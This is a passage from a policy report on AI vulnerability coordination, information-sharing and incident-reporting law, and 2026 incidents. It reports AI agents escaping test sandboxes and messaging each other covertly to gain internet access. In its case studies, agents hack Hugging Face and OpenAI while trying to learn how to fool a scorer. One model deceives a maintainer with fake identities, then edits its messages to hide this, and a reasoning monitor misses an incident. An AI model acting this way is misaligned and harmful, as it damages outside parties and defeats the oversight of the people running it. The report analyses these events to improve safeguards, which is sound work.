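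The choice of the Treasury to lead the clearinghouse drew the most criticism. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which partly explains the choice. But Moussouris pointed out that researchers and maintainers have built trust with CERT/CC over decades and have working relationships with CISA, and that the Treasury has no such relationships. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA and let it do the work. CISA answered that it was already helping to run Gold Eagle. Its role has since grown, because new cases now go into a system it manages. A maintainer who receives a report will probably deal with CISA and may never speak to anyone at the Treasury.

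This helps with trust but leaves a staffing problem. In August Moussouris warned that CERT/CC had too few analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months. An official at Carnegie Mellon said that automation and AI would analyse and rank reports before they reached the analysts. CISA, which is now responsible for the system, is also short of staff. Software can do more of the sorting, but someone still has to persuade unpaid maintainers to write patches. Critics quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* said the shortage was in capacity to repair flaws, and Anthropic's ledger supports their view.

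There may also be too many coordinators. The Linux Foundation has created Akrites to help open-source projects find and handle flaws, Chainguard has Athena, and IBM and Red Hat have Lightwell. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private efforts rather than replacing them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Each scheme was set up to prevent duplicate reports, and Lorenc hopes they will agree on whom to tell first about each flaw. Without such an agreement, a maintainer could receive reports of the same bug from several of them.

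The most worrying doubt is about data security. A database of serious, unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a hostile government, and Moussouris called it a "bug jackpot". The administration did not explain at the launch how it would protect the data. CISA has since said that VINCE-NT protects sensitive information while people work on a case. French asked the agency for more detail about its security improvements but had received no reply by publication.

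Federal systems are targets. In November, a cyber incident hit the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). The incident has no known connection with Gold Eagle. A sensible precaution would be for the clearinghouse to leave working attack code with the maintainer and keep only what its staff need to rank the flaw and contact the right people.

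Gold Eagle also depends on companies' willingness to report, which the law may affect. In July an official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the 2015 sharing law expire.

The organisations that have joined include the water industry's information-sharing centre, which passes useful findings to its members, according to WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. If a small water company hears about an urgent patch from this centre, which it already knows, it doesn't need to deal with Gold Eagle itself. In September the Federal Transit Administration told public transport agencies about the clearinghouse and invited industry partners to get in touch, in a notice carried in APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026).

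As of early December, officials do not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many flaws it has confirmed, or how many patches have followed. Moussouris urged them in August to record a baseline, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". VINCE-NT gives CISA's staff better statistics on their cases, so the agency could probably publish totals and typical repair times without describing unpatched flaws.

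## What does the law protect, and what must be reported?

Companies that share information about attacks take legal risks. A bank that warns a rival about a hijacked AI assistant might expose a customer's data, appear to collude with a competitor, or give a regulator evidence against itself. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for companies that share voluntarily. Newer laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report certain incidents.

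### What the 2015 law protects

The law applies to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system. The definition in the U.S. Code (2017) includes security vulnerabilities, methods of defeating a security control, ways of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker, the channels attackers use to control hijacked computers, and the harm an incident has caused or could cause. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a threat. One example is a rule that blocks emails containing a known planted instruction. The definition excludes measures that damage other people's systems, so the law doesn't protect hacking back.

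Suppose criminals hijack a bank's customer-service assistant, and the bank sends the address of their server to CISA and to a rival bank. If the bank does this for a cybersecurity purpose and first removes personal information that it knows is irrelevant, the law protects it in four ways:

- Nobody can successfully sue the bank for having shared the address.
- The two banks do not break antitrust law by exchanging it.
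- Journalists and competitors cannot get it from the government through a public-records request.
- Regulators cannot use it to act against the bank's lawful activities.

The protection against lawsuits generally covers a company's report to the federal government only if the company uses a process that the Department of Homeland Security operates. The main exceptions are follow-up conversations about an earlier report and a company's conversations with its own regulator. A developer that emailed the same information to the White House task force might lose this protection.

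The law also protects only the act of sharing information, so customers can still sue the bank if its carelessness let the criminals in. The U.S. Code bars state and local governments from using shared information to regulate a company's "lawful activity", but this may give less protection to a bank that has broken a security rule.

### Fourteen months of short extensions

Lawyers often call the law "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA. Congress wrote the law to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, and it then lapsed again for several days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). On 3 February, President Trump signed an extension that ran to the end of September and applied retroactively from the original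 expiry, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap funding bill then moved the end date to 11 December, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

As of 8 December 2026, the law is in force but will lapse on 11 December unless Congress acts. On 8 December, the House introduced a bipartisan bill that would extend the law and fund the government until 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending*).

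After the first lapse, Mayer Brown (2025) advised that the lapse did not remove protection from information companies had already shared. For new sharing, the firm pointed companies to an older antitrust policy statement from the Justice Department and the FTC. Congress could again make an extension retroactive, but a company's lawyers cannot count on that when they decide whether to send a warning.

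The delay is mostly due to Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will support a long extension only if it also stops the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the law with the agency. An extension should become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

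It is unclear how much sharing would stop without the law. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) cites a congressional staffer's prediction that sharing would fall by perhaps 80 to 90 percent. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote that article, leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change", but thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

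Daniel's observation doesn't refute the prediction, because the law was in force for most of the period and members of his group had already committed to sharing. A hospital or AI start-up that has never shared has less reason to start under a law that might soon expire. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups asked Congress in November to extend the protections.

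### Does the law cover information about AI?

The law does not mention AI models. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains that the law covers information about AI only if that information qualifies as an indicator or a defensive measure.

An attacker's network address is clearly an indicator, even if the attacker used a chatbot. If a developer sees someone using its model to direct hijacked computers from a particular address, other companies can search their own records for that address. CISA's checklist for reports about AI includes such addresses.

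Whether a jailbreak counts as a method of defeating a security control is arguable, and may depend on what the jailbreak does. A planted instruction that makes an AI agent send out a hospital's files looks very much like one. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent is harder to classify. The law defines security controls as protections for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems and the information on them. A developer could say that the jailbreak defeated its filter, which is software on its system. A plaintiff could reply that nobody broke into anything, and that the filter was there to protect people from chemical weapons.

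The law's definition of a cybersecurity threat also excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service. Jailbreaking a chatbot to write an offensive joke is probably excluded for this reason.

In its checklist, CISA asks companies to include the "adversarial prompt" and the model's response, which suggests the agency wants to receive jailbreaks. But this request does not mean that a jailbreak meets the law's definitions. The playbook also excludes risks to human life and health from its scope, so it is of little help with the nerve-agent example.

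The law probably does not cover a finding that a model has a dangerous capability, because it defines a threat as an action on or through a computer system. If a developer discovers that its unreleased model can plan an attack on a power grid, nobody has acted yet. The developer can share any specific flaws the model has found in the grid's software as vulnerabilities, but its general assessment of the model's skill fits the law less easily. A finding about designing pathogens would fit the definition even less well.

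This leaves a gap in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, because the law's antitrust protection is less likely to cover members' warnings about capabilities than information they share about flaws or threats.

Legal and policy specialists disagree more about how urgently the law needs changing than about what it says. Alston & Bird's *CISA Releases the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* says the law "may" cover information about AI that meets its definitions. Daniel told Roll Call he could make a good argument that the definitions already cover much of what AI requires, though he would like Congress to add distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by questioning it. CNAS is more worried about the uncertainty, noting that Homeland Security's guidance on the law, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI. It wants Congress to protect the sharing of signs of distillation,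 such as unusual patterns of queries.

The disagreement matters in practice because a company's lawyers may advise against sharing a warning even when they think the company would win in court. If the warning would benefit someone else, a modest chance of a lawsuit may be enough to keep the company from sharing it.

### What does a bank risk by reporting to Gold Eagle?

Pape reported a lawyer's warning about regulators and lawsuits. The 2015 law partly addresses that warning because it lists a security vulnerability as an example of an indicator, but a bank could still face legal trouble.

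A bank's AI tool might find a flaw in its payment system. If the bank reports the flaw on 1 March and repairs it on 1 June, but criminals use it to steal customers' money in May, the customers could not sue the bank for making the report, but they could sue over the delay in repairing the flaw. They might also want the report as proof that the bank knew about the flaw. Ropes & Gray warned in June that someone could later subpoena data from the clearinghouse, and advised companies to check that the law protects what they send.

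A regulator that cannot use the report can still ask the bank about its unrepaired flaws in an ordinary inspection. The bank would also want to know whether a submission to Gold Eagle, which the Treasury manages, counts as using the Homeland Security process. It may count because CISA helps run the reporting tool.

None of this means a bank is better off keeping quiet. A bank that knew about a flaw and didn't fix it would be in a weak position even without a report to Gold Eagle, because its own records would probably show when it found out. Reporting seems to add fairly little risk for a bank that repairs its systems promptly, and much more for one that doesn't.

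### The White House memorandum

On 7 December 2026 the White House told regulators to make voluntary reporting less risky. Its memorandum tells them to "immediately review" their policies on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to take lawful steps to encourage sharing with the government and within industry, according to Geller (2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have 12 months to do this and should propose ways to reduce the liability that can follow from a report, but companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they disclose, according to Stan (2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*).

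The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) describes the memorandum as a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the 2015 law. The memorandum could replace only part of that law. A banking regulator can promise not to punish a bank for something it voluntarily discloses, which would ease one of the main fears about Gold Eagle. But a memorandum cannot stop a customer from suing, exempt competitors from antitrust law, or bind a state attorney general. Regulators may also take most of the year to decide what they will promise.

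### What AI developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. An EU code of practice sets detailed deadlines, which developers can follow to show they comply with the act.

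The table also includes a rule CISA has been writing for critical infrastructure, because a hospital or power company hit by an AI-assisted attack would report under it.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests; the state publishes anonymised summaries | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
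| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Largely the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
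| CISA's rule (draft) | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company; a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA | Exempt from public-records requests; limits on regulatory use | No set fine; CISA can issue a subpoena and go to court |

SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it counts a developer as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. It defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke deception.

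California law and the EU code can treat the same event very differently. Suppose an AI agent gets out of a test, breaks into another company's computers and copies its data, but injures nobody. California's loss-of-control trigger would not apply, because it requires death or injury. The developer might still have to report the event in California if the agent had also deceived the people monitoring it, but lawyers could argue about how much the deception increased the risk of catastrophe. Under the EU code, a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model calls for a first report within five days, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

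None of these laws generally requires a developer to report a jailbreak that has caused no harm. However, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer could therefore have to tell California about a dangerous capability, even though the 2015 law would probably not protect voluntary disclosure of the same capability to a competitor.

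The penalties also differ greatly in size. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a prosecution is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. A developer with €20 billion in annual revenue could in principle face an EU fine of €600 million.

CISA's rule has taken much longer. Congress ordered it in 2022, and in 2024 CISA proposed a version that would cover more than 300,000 organisations, but it missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the rule. In early 2026 the rule was still a draft, and CISA aimed to finish it in May. Companies do not have to report under the rule until a final version takes effect.

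### Should companies have to report?

People who favour voluntary sharing argue that it is faster and more candid than mandatory reporting. An engineer who trusts a colleague at another company can describe a strange attack within an hour, before anyone knows how serious it is. A legal duty to report often brings in lawyers, who have good reasons to wait for the facts and write as little as possible. If an attack takes an afternoon, a report filed at California's 15-day deadline would come far too late to warn the next victim.

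However, companies can also be slow to disclose incidents when they have a choice. The Express Tribune reported that AI developers often disclosed their agents' 2026 breakouts only weeks or months later. Legal protection also does not guarantee that anyone will speak up. According to CNAS, a financial industry group learned of the ILOVEYOU virus in May 2000 hours before the US government did, but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. The 2015 law would reduce the legal risk of sharing such a warning today, but under the U.S. Code it creates no duty to share a threat indicator or to act on one.

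The case for required reporting is strongest for serious incidents that embarrass the developer. A company gains little by volunteering that its model broke into someone else's network, and may lose customers or face a lawsuit. Required reporting also lets officials compare companies. Without it, the most open developer may be the only one to report its failures, and so look the most dangerous.

American aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of an accident. Pilots can also report mistakes and near misses to a confidential system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. AI laws could similarly require the basic facts of a serious incident to be reported within a few days, while reports of near misses and jailbreaks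 go to a body that cannot punish anyone.

The comparison is imperfect because NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, while there are only a few frontier developers. In AI, a rule against using voluntary reports for punishment would therefore matter more than anonymity.

The usefulness of required reporting also depends on which events trigger it. A law that covers only deaths and billion-dollar losses will miss most of the events other developers could learn from, while one that covers every odd behaviour will give officials more reports than they can handle. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches seems a better compromise than California's injury requirement, because an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer shows that something is badly wrong even if nobody gets hurt.

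American reporting duties may change. Ropes & Gray note that a December 2025 order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI regulation, and Congress could replace state laws with a national one. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

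A national law could spare developers from filing different reports to California, New York and the federal government. But under a standard as demanding as the one in Anthropic's draft, officials would have to prove an imminent risk before they could act, and for that they would need early and detailed information from developers. If Congress overrode the reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, it would have to replace them with duties at least as strong for officials' power to act to be of much use.

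## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about these arrangements?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations while developers and government testers were measuring the agents' hacking skills. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone outside the tests. The companies involved already had red teams, outside evaluators and an agreement to warn one another, so the incidents are a good test of how well those arrangements work.

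### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and bring back a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, virtual computers that it meant to keep off the internet. But the agents could fetch software packages from an internal store that could reach the internet.

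Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, agents leave one another notes in the software store and later reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a cyber evaluation take control of the store | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
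| 4–7 July | The store fails; OpenAI repairs it and resumes cyber evaluations | OpenAI's security staff; the store's maker, JFrog, from 6 July |
| 8–10 July | Agents set up a new message board, reach the internet again and find login details that Hugging Face users had exposed | Nobody at OpenAI, apparently |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion that week |
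| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public and law enforcement, but not who did it |
| 19 July | Agents take control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alert starts OpenAI's investigation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the two attacks | Hugging Face on the 20th, the public on the 21st |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data to places where anyone could see it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the attacker had tampered with the company's public models and datasets.

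### What were the agents after?

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

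Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag.

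Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. They did not need to fool it, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got the flag. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed days earlier.

This corrected OpenAI's initial statement of 21 July that the models were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database (OpenAI, 2026). Hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack, but removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, might have.

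Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. Others took part after another agent told them to. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the rest.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators said they had disclosed any redactions that were important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official starting date as 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July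 or later.

Readers commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that the investigators could not question the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though it had taken part in the attack. One commenter argued that nobody should call the work independent while OpenAI can redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

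The findings about motive are still fairly credible, since the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and reached a conclusion that differed from OpenAI's. The bigger problem is that the agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, so the investigators did not assess them. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI to explain why it missed the warnings.

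### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's own staff had seen its agents communicating and reaching the internet, so the company did not need a red team to discover this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) uses the technical report to show that the company failed to act on several signs.

The alert on 27 June was probably the best opportunity to intervene. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the software store as a message board, but the run continued. A different group dealt with the store's failure on 5 July, and the leaders in charge did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI had trouble passing a warning between its own teams, which no agreement between companies would have solved.

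One part of the usual process did work. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw that agents had used to take over the store, and blocked that route itself. But the agents found another way out within about two days. Coordinated disclosure can protect other users of the same software from a particular flaw, but gives much less protection against an agent that keeps looking for new ones.

OpenAI also ran these evaluations without protections that its customers get. Its AI monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, were not running. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it ran the check. The June alert also shows that a warning is useful only if someone has the authority and the willingness to stop the run.

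The changes OpenAI announced in August address both problems:

- It requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.
- Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
- OpenAI is isolating its sandboxes more strictly and training agents to stop safely when a task is broken.
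- It paused some training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

### The attack on OpenAI's own computers

OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in only because agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July the agents gained full control of a group of research computers that ran the company's test machines. OpenAI says these agents ran on a second internal model, from the same family as the later Astra models, and used keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store.

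The agents also obtained credentials for several of OpenAI's internal services and may have exposed part of its test infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or products. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version.

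METR and Redwood did not investigate these events, so almost everything the public knows about them comes from OpenAI. Platformer points out that no rule required the company to publish so much detail. California's reporting law, for example, covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's description of the alerts it missed could help the state's case. If it does, other companies may be less willing to publish full accounts of their mistakes.

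### Could another organisation's warning have helped?

Hugging Face was the first to announce the attack publicly, five days before OpenAI did and without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after the attack. It also told OpenAI that the address of OpenAI's software store had appeared in its investigation.

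The public announcement on 16 July did not include that address. If Hugging Face had already found it and published it or sent it to a trusted group of AI companies, OpenAI might have recognised it immediately, in time to stop the evaluations before agents took over its research computers on 19 July. This is the clearest case in which sharing an ordinary technical detail could have prevented part of an incident. Hugging Face is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, so it could not have used the Forum's channel as a member.

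An earlier warning from OpenAI might have helped others too. OpenAI first told the public about the message board on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. By then, agents in a British government test had also left messages for one another.

The attack also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyse its records with leading commercial models, but the requests contained real attack commands, so the models' filters blocked them. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted defenders. Companies would benefit from arranging such access before an attack, when they have time to prove who they are.

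### The British test that reached real people

UK AISI had a similar incident a few days after OpenAI's announcement, but its agents did not have to escape because the institute had given them internet access to download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the test and took actions against real people or organisations.

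Claude Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 actions the institute counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

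The agents acted between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Before publishing its report on 4 August, the institute told GitHub, which hosted the project, about the incident and worked with it to notify users the agent had contacted. The institute also contacted other affected parties.

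UK AISI disclosed this much faster than most developers disclosed their incidents, but it already had reasons to be careful. On 21 July, it had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident the same day. Forkast reports that Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days before Mythos 5's first unauthorised action in the British test.

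A public warning therefore existed, and at least one developer stopped testing soon afterwards. The institute admits that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It is unclear whether Anthropic told the institute about its pause. A call between the two that week could have prevented the incident if the institute had then cut off internet access.

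In some of the runs, a mistake also made the challenge look impossible to solve without going beyond the test. This probably encouraged the attacks, as impossible tasks had at OpenAI, but it does not fully explain them, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still attacked outsiders.

### Did Mythos 5 know that its targets were real?

The institute and Anthropic published separate studies of this question on 23 October. Anthropic's study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), reports unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and notes that the institute no longer gives models internet access by default.

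In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in other companies' models. UK AISI (2026) points out that this also matters outside tests, because people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervising them.

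These results weaken a common excuse for bad behaviour in tests, that the model knew it was being tested. If a model's stated belief has little effect on what it does, evaluators should take an attack in a simulation seriously even when the model wrote that nobody was real.

The institute now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a solution. It tested the models without their usual cyber filters, but this is less reassuring than it would be if every customer's model had those filters. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited customers without the filters that protect Fable 5, its public version.

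### Incidents that came to light late

*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other companies disclosed similar cases after OpenAI's announcement, often late and sometimes only after outsiders had found them.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then used stolen login details to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the third, an internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

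The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, and the company disclosed it on 9 September. The outside review was therefore useful before METR had published anything.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had mistaken the internet for a simulation. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them partly to Claude's motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September the company said it had relied too heavily on what Claude claimed to believe. A short reporting deadline would have produced the first, more comforting explanation, so reporting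 rules need to allow for corrections.

Anthropic had described milder forms of both behaviours when it released earlier models, but its audits before release did not reveal how serious they could become. It had never tested a model on a hacking task that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. In a test of this kind that it has since added, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic also tried a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the events as not real.

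A warning between companies could have helped here too. Irregular, an evaluation firm, built all the tests in which Anthropic's four incidents occurred. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, OpenAI disclosed in August that Irregular had also accidentally left some of OpenAI's models connected to the internet, and that the models had hacked a real target. If anyone had noticed the mistake after the January incident, warning Irregular's other clients could have led them to check their own tests.

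According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

### The model that applied for visas

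Tests can also affect the outside world without hacking. Stan reports that an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, and that this became the first case for the White House task force formed after the summer's incidents.

The case fits poorly into the channels that companies have built. Filling in a visa form does not require exploiting a software flaw, so there may be nothing to patch and no attacker's address to share. The officials who process visa applications need to know about such behaviour, but they do not normally belong to a cybersecurity sharing group. A developer that limited its red-teaming to break-ins could easily overlook it. A simple rule that blocks test models from submitting forms to real websites would prevent much of it.

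### The federal guidance of October

On 16 October, CISA, the NSA and CAISSI (formerly CAISI) issued joint voluntary guidance on testing powerful AI agents safely. It is the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). By then, Google and Meta had also reported that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Many researchers at the leading companies thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes over the summer.

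Much of the advice would have applied directly to those cases. The agencies tell developers to search test systems for hidden communication between agents, which OpenAI's staff saw but did not fully understand. They also tell developers to have a policy on when to shut down a test, and to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart one. Such a policy might have stopped the OpenAI run on 27 June or delayed the restart on 7 July.

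The agencies also warn against relying only on AI to watch other AI. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading developers were doing almost that, because their tests produce too much data for people to read. The experience with Anthropic's monitor supports the warning. But human staff could not have read 70,000 messages in a few days either, so the more dependable protection is a barrier that works even if nobody notices what an agent is doing.

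Finally, the guidance encourages developers to let independent auditors check their test environments. Most of the red-teaming that companies and governments arranged before the summer tested models and their safeguards, but the weak point in several of these incidents was the environment around the model. Critics told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small research groups such as METR and Redwood, and asked why they do not use established cybersecurity firms. OpenAI brought in one such firm, CrowdStrike, to check its findings, but only after the break-in. The two kinds of expert would be most useful working together before a test begins, because security firms know how to find an unintended route to the internet and METR's researchers know how an agent with an impossible task might use it.

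## Does red-teaming reduce security incidents?

Red-teaming probably prevents some incidents, but nobody knows how many. No published study appears to link red-teaming of AI systems to how often attackers compromise or misuse them. Researchers have mostly measured the flaws that testers find and, less often, what happens to those flaws afterwards.

### Four measures

A bank that hires a red team to attack its AI assistant could judge the work in four ways, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another.

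| Measure | At the bank | Evidence for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Testers find 12 ways to hijack the assistant | Plentiful |
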